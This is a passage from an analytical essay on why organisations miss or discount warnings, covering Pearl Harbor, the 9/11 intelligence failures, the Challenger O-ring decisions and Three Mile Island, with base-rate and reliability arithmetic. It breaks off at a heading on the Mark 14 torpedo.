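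Two commanders in Hawaii described the coming attack quite closely. On 31 March, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who led the Army's and Navy's air forces there, signed the U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They thought an air attack was the most likely and dangerous threat to Oahu. It would probably come from carriers within 300 miles, and a raid at dawn could well achieve complete surprise despite any patrols. They wanted to search the sea in every direction each day, but they had the aircraft and crews to do so for only a very short period, so they proposed to begin only when intelligence showed that a raid was probable "within rather narrow time limits". This plan, like Israel's in 1973, depended on a warning from somebody else.

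In *Critical Period*, part of its 1944 report, the Army Pearl Harbor Board compared such documents with the commanders' later testimony. Kimmel told the board that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack. Bloch called the attack a complete surprise, though he had signed the agreement based on the Martin and Bellinger estimate. Both statements may have been sincere, since an officer can rank a danger first in a plan without expecting it on a particular day.

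### Where the last warnings stopped

On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel a message and told him to treat it as a war warning. It listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible Japanese targets. The Army sent a similar message to General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii. Both men received the warning and believed that war was near, but Short decided that sabotage was his main danger. His men parked their aircraft close together to guard them, and American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* describes the Japanese finding the planes wing to wing. Short had told Washington that he was on alert against sabotage, and nobody there replied that this was not enough. The warning failed at the third step, when Short made the wrong decision in response to it, and Washington missed the chance to correct him.

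Short also assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army's radar was fully operational. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, remarked that surprise includes contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Early in December, Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told him that he had lost track of Japan's main carriers. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu, without Layton knowing. Layton thought they were probably in home waters, where they had been during earlier radio silences. Neither man believed that the missing carriers meant danger to Hawaii.

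On the morning of the attack, officers in Washington read an order telling Japan's ambassador to deliver a message at 1 p.m., which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. Colonel Rufus Bratton of Army intelligence suspected that the hour mattered and tried to reach General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, who was out riding. Marshall wrote a warning shortly before noon. Atmospheric conditions had blocked the Army's radio link to Hawaii, so the signal office sent the message by commercial telegraph. Although Bratton and Marshall had taken the threat seriously and acted on it, the warning reached General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, only after the raid.

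The Navy in Hawaii received a warning of its own about an hour before the bombs fell. The destroyer Ward reported at 6.53 that it had attacked a small submarine near the harbour entrance. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* says that there had been many false reports of submarines, but no ship had fired on one before. The watch officer sent another destroyer to help, but busy telephone lines and repeated requests for confirmation slowed the report on its way up, and most of the hour went on deciding whether to believe it. Kimmel heard of it at 7.35 and was on his way to headquarters when the attack began at 7.55.

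The Army's clue came at 7.02, when two privates at the Opana radar station, on the north of the island, saw an unusually large echo about 130 miles away. They telephoned the information centre, where the only officer left was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot with almost no training for the post. Tyler knew that American bombers were due from California and told the privates not to worry. His explanation was sensible for a small formation, and the bombers did fly in during the raid, but the privates had not told him how many aircraft the echo suggested. No one passed the report to the Navy.

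A general alert at 7.20 could not have stopped the attack, but it would have given crews half an hour to man their guns and get some fighters into the air. According to The New York Review of Books, most historians blame Short and Kimmel, while a revisionist school blames President Roosevelt. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 066* argues that Kimmel took the blame while officials in Washington who were at least as responsible kept their posts. The record supports spreading the blame beyond Hawaii, because officials in Washington did not share the September cable or correct Short's reply.

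### The arithmetic of false alarms

Dismissing a warning can be reasonable even when the alarm is fairly accurate. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of attacks and sounds falsely on 5% of quiet days, and attacks come on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, the alarm would sound for 90 of the 100 attacks and on 4,995 of the 99,900 quiet days. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, would be correct.

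If C is the cost of responding and L is the loss that a response averts when an attack is real, responding to every alarm pays on average only when

0.018 × L > C

So the loss a response prevents must be more than about 56 times its cost. A response that halts training and exhausts crews may fail this test, while a less disruptive one, such as spreading out parked aircraft, passes easily.

Better detection barely lowers the loss needed to justify a response. Even if the alarm caught every attack, the loss would have to be about 51 times the cost of responding. Cutting false alarms from 5% of quiet days to 0.5% would instead lower that multiple to about 6.5. Combining sources also helps. If two independent alarms of the original kind sound on the same day, the chance of an attack rises to about 24%, and a response is justified when the loss is about four times the cost. Divided offices lose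 this benefit when they don't share their warnings. The Ward's submarine and the Opana echo came from different instruments in different services, and together they were much stronger evidence of an attack than either was alone.

The calculation also depends heavily on how common attacks are. An attack on one day in 1,000 might be a fair estimate for a tense peace, but by December 1941 Washington expected war at any time. If an officer had put the chance of an attack on Hawaii on a given day at 1 in 20, the same single alarm would have been right about half the time. Officers in Hawaii erred by raising their estimate of the chance of war with Japan much more than their estimate of the chance of a raid on Oahu.

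*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) treats an analyst's warning as a choice between alerting a leader now and waiting until the situation is clearer. A later warning is more likely to be right, but it leaves less time to act. The officers who asked the Ward to confirm its report were making the same trade-off.

Repeated false alarms wear people down. With the numbers above, an officer on a two-year posting would hear about 37 alarms, learn that alarms mean nothing, and have nearly an even chance of leaving before any attack showed him otherwise. Armed forces also tire physically. Martin and Bellinger warned that crews could stay at the highest state of readiness for only a short time, and that their fitness to fly would fall rapidly even at the next lower states.

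The CIA review mentions three alerts in Hawaii before December 1941, on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October, and says that Wohlstetter examined how they affected reactions that December. It dates all three to 1941, but the June alert was in 1940. Washington ordered the Army in Hawaii to prepare for a raid from across the Pacific, but none came.

The best evidence of lost credibility comes from Israel. In May 1973, five months before the October war, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely than it later did in October, but no attack came in May. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), citing the scholar Michael Handel, reports that David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers because of this false alarm. Elazar was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues.

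A correct warning can damage a forecaster's reputation too. Betts cites the political scientist Avi Shlaim, who noted that an attacker may cancel his plans once he has lost surprise, which makes an accurate forecast look false. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, adds that even governments may not notice such successes, because they can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. People who judge warning officers by their record of correct forecasts will therefore tend to underrate them.

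### Betts and Dahl on prevention

Wohlstetter concluded that governments should make plans that would work even if warnings were uncertain. The CIA's reviewer, Lyman Kirkpatrick, thought this less necessary in the 1960s than she supposed, because post-war reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. The political scientist Betts argued that no reform could remove such weaknesses completely, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often hear a correct estimate and reject it. He therefore blamed major failures mostly on the psychology of leaders and less on analysts who miss data.

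Betts argues that each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. A devil's advocate becomes easy to ignore once everyone knows that his job is to argue against the prevailing view. Merging agencies can reduce confusion but also removes rival opinions. If leaders instead give several advocates an equal hearing, they strengthen wrong arguments along with right ones, and they have little time and may lack the expertise to choose between them. Israel's experience fits this argument, since its army's dissenting unit did not prevent the surprise attack of 2023.

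This shows that no set of reforms can prevent every surprise, but governments may still be able to make surprises rarer. Betts accepted that small improvements were possible and worth having. It is harder to work out which improvements help.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compared failures with successes, which many earlier studies of surprise had not done. He found that prevention required precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders willing to listen to it. He gave much less weight to imagination or to connecting scattered clues. His natural comparison with Pearl Harbor is the Battle of Midway, six months later. Navy codebreakers in Hawaii worked out the target and approximate date of a Japanese attack, partly by tricking the Japanese into repeating a false report about Midway's water supply. Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, accepted their forecast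 and had his carriers waiting.

The arithmetic above supports Dahl's preference for precision, since reducing false alarms raises an alarm's credibility more than improving detection does. Dahl and Betts also disagree less than they seem to. Both think leaders often ignore good warnings, and they differ mainly over whether better intelligence collection can change this.

Leaders' receptiveness has to be judged on evidence from before the outcome, such as how often they met their intelligence officers. If it is judged by whether they acted, receptive leaders will always seem to have done better. Nimitz's regular dealings with Layton, whom he kept in post, are the right kind of evidence. Precise intelligence may also be unavailable, so a government that acts only on precise warnings will sometimes wait for one that never comes. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that intelligence is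 not designed to predict specific events, and the CIA's *Strategic Warning* points out that the Allies achieved tactical surprise in Normandy in 1944 although the Germans fully expected an invasion.

### The warnings before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the group led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. *The 9/11 Commission Report*, published in July 2004 after a national inquiry, found that intelligence agencies had reported an unusual number of threats in the spring and summer before the attacks, and that CIA director George Tenet was very worried. But most of the reports pointed to attacks overseas, and none gave a time, place or method.

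On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to headquarters and to the New York office. He had noticed several men of interest to investigators at local flight schools, and suggested that bin Laden might be sending students to train in American civil aviation. He proposed that the FBI compile a list of the schools, build contacts with them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information about their students. The New York office took no action, and the headquarters managers the memo was addressed to, who could have acted on it, did not see it before the attacks.

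In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion while learning to fly a large jet. They argued with headquarters over whether they had grounds for a warrant to search his belongings. Tenet was told of the case but treated it as the FBI's business, and the bureau's acting director did not hear of it until after the attacks. The FBI also had the Phoenix memo but did not connect it to the case. The commission doubted that the memo would have uncovered the plot by itself, but thought it might have made officials take Moussaoui more seriously.

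The case of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi is more serious, because the government had their names. CIA officers tracked the two men to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that Mihdhar had an American visa. In March they learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. They did not put the men on the State Department's watchlist or effectively inform the FBI. The two men lived for months in San Diego, where Hazmi's name was in the telephone directory. Mihdhar later left the country and returned in July 2001.

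An FBI analyst working at the CIA pieced the story together in late August 2001, and officials added Mihdhar and Hazmi to the watchlist. When the FBI's New York office began to look for Mihdhar, an agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer Cole asked to join the search. Headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases and the search relied on intelligence material. He wrote back angrily that someday somebody would die. An inexperienced agent received the search as a routine assignment, with thirty days to complete it. Mihdhar and Hazmi were among the hijackers of the airliner that struck the Pentagon.

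Officials called the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigations "the wall". It grew out of legal limits on the use of surveillance and 1995 Justice Department procedures meant to stop prosecutors from using intelligence powers to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. The commission found that officials applied the procedures far more widely than intended, and that the analyst who excluded the agent had misunderstood them. The wall had little to do with the CIA's earlier failure to tell others about the two men. CIA officers either left that task to somebody else or believed somebody had already done it.

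The base-rate argument offers little defence for leaving two known al-Qaeda associates off a watchlist, because adding them would have taken almost no effort and even a small chance of preventing an attack justified it. The argument can excuse a manager who gave the Phoenix memo low priority among many leads, since most suspicious students are not hijackers and interviewing all of them would have taken a lot of work. Dahl's standard of precision does not quite fit the watchlist failure either, because the agencies had exact information about the two men and none about their plan. The commission thought that finding them might have disrupted the plot, though nobody can know whether the others would have gone ahead.

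The commission described failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called imagination the most important. It used the word to mean an organised procedure in which someone works out how an enemy might carry out a surprise attack, lists the signs that preparations would produce, has agencies look for those signs, and plans defences. Several people had already thought of using an airliner as a weapon, though readers often take the commission to mean that nobody had. Hijackers of an Air France flight in 1994 may have meant to crash it in Paris, and Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had considered the use of aircraft in attacks. American analysts had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks after Pearl Harbor, but the commission found that the agencies had hardly tried them on al-Qaeda's possible use of aircraft. If they had, suspicious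 students at flight schools would have been on the list of signs, and the Phoenix memo would have gone to someone who was looking for such reports.

Schelling had similarly warned in his 1962 foreword of "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". But imagination also gives agencies more scenarios to watch, and each adds false alarms, so the commission's remedy has the kind of drawback that Betts described. The remedy works best when the signs are easy to check, as they were at the flight schools.

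Complacency describes the agencies better than some of the people in them. Tenet was worried, and the agents in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York all tried to act. But senior officials had known for years that the agencies shared information badly, and most of the intelligence reforms proposed in the 1990s had never been carried out.

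## Survival taken as proof of safety: Challenger and Three Mile Island

A dangerous machine's operating record can mislead the organisation that runs it. When a fault appears and nothing bad follows, staff may take this as evidence that the fault is harmless.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The cycle begins when a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers analyse the anomaly and find grounds for thinking it will stay within safe limits, and managers record it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returns safely, both groups count it as further evidence that the judgement was right. When a larger anomaly appears, they compare it with what they have already accepted rather than with the original design, so they tolerate a little more each time.

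### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters had steel cases made of stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), with the second ring as a backup for the first. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly, but in a 1977 test the joint opened. In a January 1979 memo, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated in 1986, found no reply to the memo.

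Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in flight, but it did on the shuttle's second mission, and the damage recurred in different forms. Erosion occurred when a jet of gas ate into a ring that had already sealed. Blow-by, which was more worrying, occurred when gas got past a ring before it sealed and left soot behind it.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
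| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Not raised at the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted, because a ring had sealed in a test with more damage than the predicted maximum |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Blow-by in two field joints and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
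| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and the secondary ring eroded | A formal constraint on launches, waived for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two field joints | Not mentioned at the top-level review for the next flight |

Later decisions followed the one made after 41-B. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held pressure in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. The ring that failed on 51-B had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal that this one did not. He therefore had later nozzle joints tested at a higher pressure.

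But the leak test itself contributed to the damage. It forced air through the joint and left holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and these holes focused hot gas on the rubber. Inspectors found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights. After Marshall raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had field joint damage. As the test pressure for nozzle joints increased, the proportion of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Managers at NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection, but they had a reason to accept it, since a gentler test could pass a ring that was not sealing.

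In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the field joint as a part whose single failure could destroy the shuttle, because the second ring might lose contact as the joint opened. Managers still cited the second ring as a backup when they approved flights. After 51-C, Thiokol concluded in an 18-page analysis that cold had made blow-by more likely. By the top-level review at headquarters, the analysis had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Vaughan called this kind of loss structural secrecy. Each level of a hierarchy summarises for the next, so important information can disappear without anyone hiding it.

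Engineers grew alarmed during 1985. In Thiokol's tests that spring, a compressed ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president in July that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that work on the seals needed to speed up but that flights could safely continue in the meantime. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, who drafted the request to close this one, later told the Presidential Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". On 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a clerical error.

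### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time on 28 January. In a teleconference with Marshall the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and would seal more slowly. When Marshall's people asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone pointed out that flight 61-A had shown soot at 75°F.

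George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that NASA might then have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers broke off to confer. One of them, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour they recommended launching.

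Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but that night Thiokol's engineers believed they had to show that it was not. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Presidential Commission. They could not have proved that a cold joint would fail, because five of the six field joints held the next day. Challenger took off with its O-rings at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew. The officials with final authority over the launch had not heard of Thiokol's objection.

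Better use of the existing data might have strengthened the engineers' case. The managers compared the temperatures of flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights that inspectors could examine. The boosters from one other warmer flight sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The pattern is weaker if nozzle joints are included, since about half of the warmer flights then show some damage, which may help explain why experienced people missed it.

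Mulloy's worry about April was a reasonable objection to a permanent rule, but the decision that night concerned only one launch. Thiokol had suggested earlier that day that NASA could wait until noon or the afternoon. A delay of a few hours or a day would have done very little harm compared with the loss of a crew.

### Whether the managers gambled

Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. Scholars call this the "amoral calculator" view, in which decision-makers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and choose to break it. The Presidential Commission gave this view some support by finding that Thiokol's management reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol also had a commercial motive to please NASA. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor, although his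 memo treated that as a reason to fix the seals quickly.

Vaughan rejected this view. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, under which a waiver was a formal and familiar step. Gambling deliberately would also have been a very bad choice, since an accident would hurt NASA and Thiokol far more than a delay. And the engineers had agreed to earlier flights. Boisjoly said his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions had been one set of test results, which showed the second ring keeping contact for the first 170 milliseconds.

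Her account explains the years before the accident better than the night before the launch. By the summer of 1985, few people working on the O-rings thought the damage was normal. Marshall had imposed its constraint, Thiokol had set up a task force, and in September Marshall's director of engineering complained that the work seemed to lack priority. These people thought the problem was serious but that they could safely keep flying while they solved it. On 27 January, the engineers who opposed launching applied the accepted standard of staying within past experience, and the managers departed from it.

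Charles Perrow later objected that Vaughan's explanation had replaced power with culture. Power does help explain why Thiokol's managers gave way in the teleconference, where they were arguing with their main customer. But it doesn't explain why Marshall's managers saw so little to fear, and Vaughan's cycle does. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's view that the managers had known "(or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. There is much stronger evidence that they should have known than that they knew, and that failure makes the launch a clear case of institutional complacency.

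### What 24 safe flights could prove

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

The flight record can test these figures. If the chance of a loss is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. The highest value of p that still gives such a run a 5% chance comes from

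(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.117

At 95% confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 12%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, and after s failures in n trials it puts the chance of failure on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no failures in 24 flights, that is 1 in 26, or about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because the starting assumption is probably too pessimistic for a machine that skilled people designed to work. But NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure from the flight record alone at 95% confidence, which would take more than 800 years at one launch a day.

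The 24 safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers'. After the loss of the 25th flight, the evidence favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

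This arithmetic wrongly assumes that all flights were alike. None of the 24 had flown with joints below 53°F, so they offered very little evidence about a launch at 31°F. The arithmetic also counts flights with burned O-rings as full successes, which Feynman thought was the central mistake. Some officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion on one flight went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge has not fallen, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

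Solid rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, almost all without crews. NASA's managers argued that the Shuttle was safer than this record suggested because engineers take more care over rockets that carry people. Feynman accepted that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Engineers also disagreed with one another. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300.

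Feynman also examined those engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so he was not just reasoning backwards from the part that had failed. He found good engineering and serious attention to faults, but also standards that had slipped. At first NASA wanted sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would allow in service. When turbine blades began to crack, it set the service limit at the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack, and some argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure. Each step had a plausible reason, as did the decisions about the O-rings.

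### Experiments on near misses

Laboratory studies suggest that individuals make the same mistake. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. In the paper's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although luck accounted for the difference between the near miss and the failure.

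In further experiments, students were paid to run a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive in conditions that might wreck its wheels. All of them saw data on how often the wheels failed. One group also read about earlier risky drives that had ended without damage, and was more likely to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made this group feel safer, even though the next drive was just as dangerous.

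Taking comfort from a near miss can be rational. If people do not know the failure rate, survival should lower their estimate a little, as it does in the calculation for the shuttle. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but it fits their rover experiments poorly because the students already had the failure data. The experiments tested individual choices in short exercises where nobody could be hurt, whereas groups of specialists made NASA's decisions over several years. The results show that people, including NASA staff, tend to take too much comfort from near misses, but not how much this contributed to the loss of Challenger.

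Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of the normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They identified recurring conditions, including production pressure, workplace culture and a lack of bad consequences. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies and treat the review as a sign that the pattern applies to any organisation managing risk under competition.

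The review cannot support such a broad claim. Researchers who write about normalisation have usually found a case of it, and many of the cases come from accident investigations. Such studies can show that the pattern occurs in many industries, but not how common it is, how often it ends in an accident, or how often an organisation notices the drift and corrects it. To find out, researchers would have to record anomalies at many organisations before anyone knew the outcome and then follow them all.

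A later NASA accident came closer to testing Vaughan's account. Pieces of insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 foam broke the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and its crew of seven died on the return to Earth. The investigators compared the accident to Challenger. Vaughan had published her account seven years earlier, so she could not have fitted it to Columbia. This is good evidence that NASA was prone to the pattern, though it comes from a single organisation.

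### The warning from Davis-Besse

The crucial near miss before the Three Mile Island accident happened at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve on the reactor there stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and thought the reactor had plenty of water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up into the tank. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at about 9% of full power and was not damaged.

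Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, investigated. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, proposed that the company tell operators at its other plants when to leave the emergency pumps running. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn made the same case more forcefully, warning that a similar event at full power could uncover the reactor's core and damage the fuel. Staff in the department that dealt with customers worried that, following his instruction, operators might fill the system completely with water, which could damage it. In August they asked another department to resolve the question, but it gave no clear answer, and the company did not send out the instruction.

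Outsiders had noticed the problem too. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, independently worked out that the water level in the pressuriser could mislead operators, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse for months before he got a meeting with two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

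Six days later a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, was running at 97% power. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators saw the level in the pressuriser rise and cut back the emergency cooling, as the crew at Davis-Besse had done. Nobody closed the valve behind the stuck one for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

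High temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve should have alerted the operators to the leak. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to high readings and discounted these. This was normalisation of deviance on a small scale, and it deprived them of one of their few clues.

Dunn's warning failed for a different reason. His colleagues at Babcock & Wilcox received it, and some believed it, but they never reached a decision because two departments each left the question to the other. Nobody there came to regard the error at Davis-Besse as normal, so the case is closer to the divided offices before Pearl Harbor than to the O-rings. The remedy would have required little more than a letter to a handful of plants.

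President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It accepted that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it traced those mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lessons of Davis-Besse. It criticised the regulator and the industry for concentrating on equipment and large pipe breaks while neglecting people and small failures. It found that years of operation without known harm to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction, and it called above all for a change of attitude.

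### Perrow's reply and Sagan's evidence

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a change of attitude would not be enough, because two properties make accidents unavoidable in some systems. The first is complex interactions, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so quickly that operators have little time or slack to recover. When a system has both, small failures will eventually combine in a way no one has foreseen, however alert the staff are. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts and connections.

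The Kemeny Commission also thought an accident like Three Mile Island was bound to happen eventually, but only because of correctable failings, whereas Perrow thought even a well-run plant would have accidents.

The earlier incident at Davis-Besse is a problem for Perrow's view of this accident. A valve had stuck and misled operators there too, and Kelly, Dunn and Michelson had all understood how. Perrow could answer, as Wohlstetter argued about Pearl Harbor, that the right memo stands out only after the event. But that answer is weaker here because Dunn had named the mistake, described the damage it could do and drafted the remedy.

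The later record also counts against a strong version of Perrow's theory. After 1979 the regulator set up an office under Michelson to study operating experience, and the industry founded an institute that inspected plants and shared their lessons. American companies have since run around a hundred reactors for more than four decades without another core melting. Thousands of years of reactor operation are much better evidence than 24 shuttle flights, although they are weak evidence about accidents much rarer than one in a thousand reactor-years. Perrow never said how often normal accidents should occur, so it is hard to decide what record would refute him. Challenger does not support his theory either, because he did not class it as a normal accident, since engineers knew of the faulty part and had warned about it.

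In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's ideas against those of researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These researchers argued that organisations can run hazardous systems very safely if leaders put safety first, train constantly, learn from mistakes and provide backups. Sagan chose what looked like a hard case for Perrow, the American nuclear forces, which had strict discipline, ample money and no known accidental nuclear explosion.

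He found many close calls. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots rushed to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer stopped them. Three days later, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon.

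Sagan's most telling example is a safety measure. The Air Force kept an armed B-52 bomber circling near Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had really destroyed the early-warning radar there. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base, Sagan argued, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time and mistaken this for the start of a Soviet attack. The backup had created a new way to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, as the leak test had done with the O-rings.

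Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He added that organisations often fail to learn from close calls because they blame junior staff, keep the details secret and present the outcome as proof that the safeguards worked. His critics could answer that the safeguards did work, since none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war. The record cannot settle this, because 77 years without an accidental nuclear war since the first Soviet nuclear test rule out only a risk above about 4% a year, by the same formula used for the shuttle flights.

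Sagan's cases show that alertness alone was not enough. The guard at Duluth and the radar operators were trying hard not to miss an attack, and their vigilance contributed to the false alarms. Complacency explains the O-rings well and Three Mile Island in large part, but it explains little about the wiring in Wisconsin. For dangers like the one at Thule, Perrow preferred to simplify the system or give it up. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped flying bombers with nuclear weapons on airborne alert.

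## Judges of risk who depend on the technology: torpedoes, leaded petrol and the 737 MAX

NASA's Marshall center managed the shuttle's boosters and also judged whether they were safe to fly. Many organisations are in a similar position, because the people who design, sell or promote a technology usually know most about its dangers. But they stand to lose money, time or reputation if it is found to be unsafe, and they have a good deal of control over whether anyone reaches that finding. They decide how much proof a complaint needs, and the product usually stays in use until the proof arrives. They also choose the tests, and without anyone lying, they may unintentionally leave out the conditions in which the product fails. Unlike the normalisation of deviance, this problem doesn't depend on a run of lucky escapes, because missing evidence counts in the product's favour from the first day.

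The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance judged a torpedo it had designed itself. The American government let the leaded petrol industry supply most of the evidence on the fuel's risks. The aviation regulator relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the checking of the 737 MAX.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

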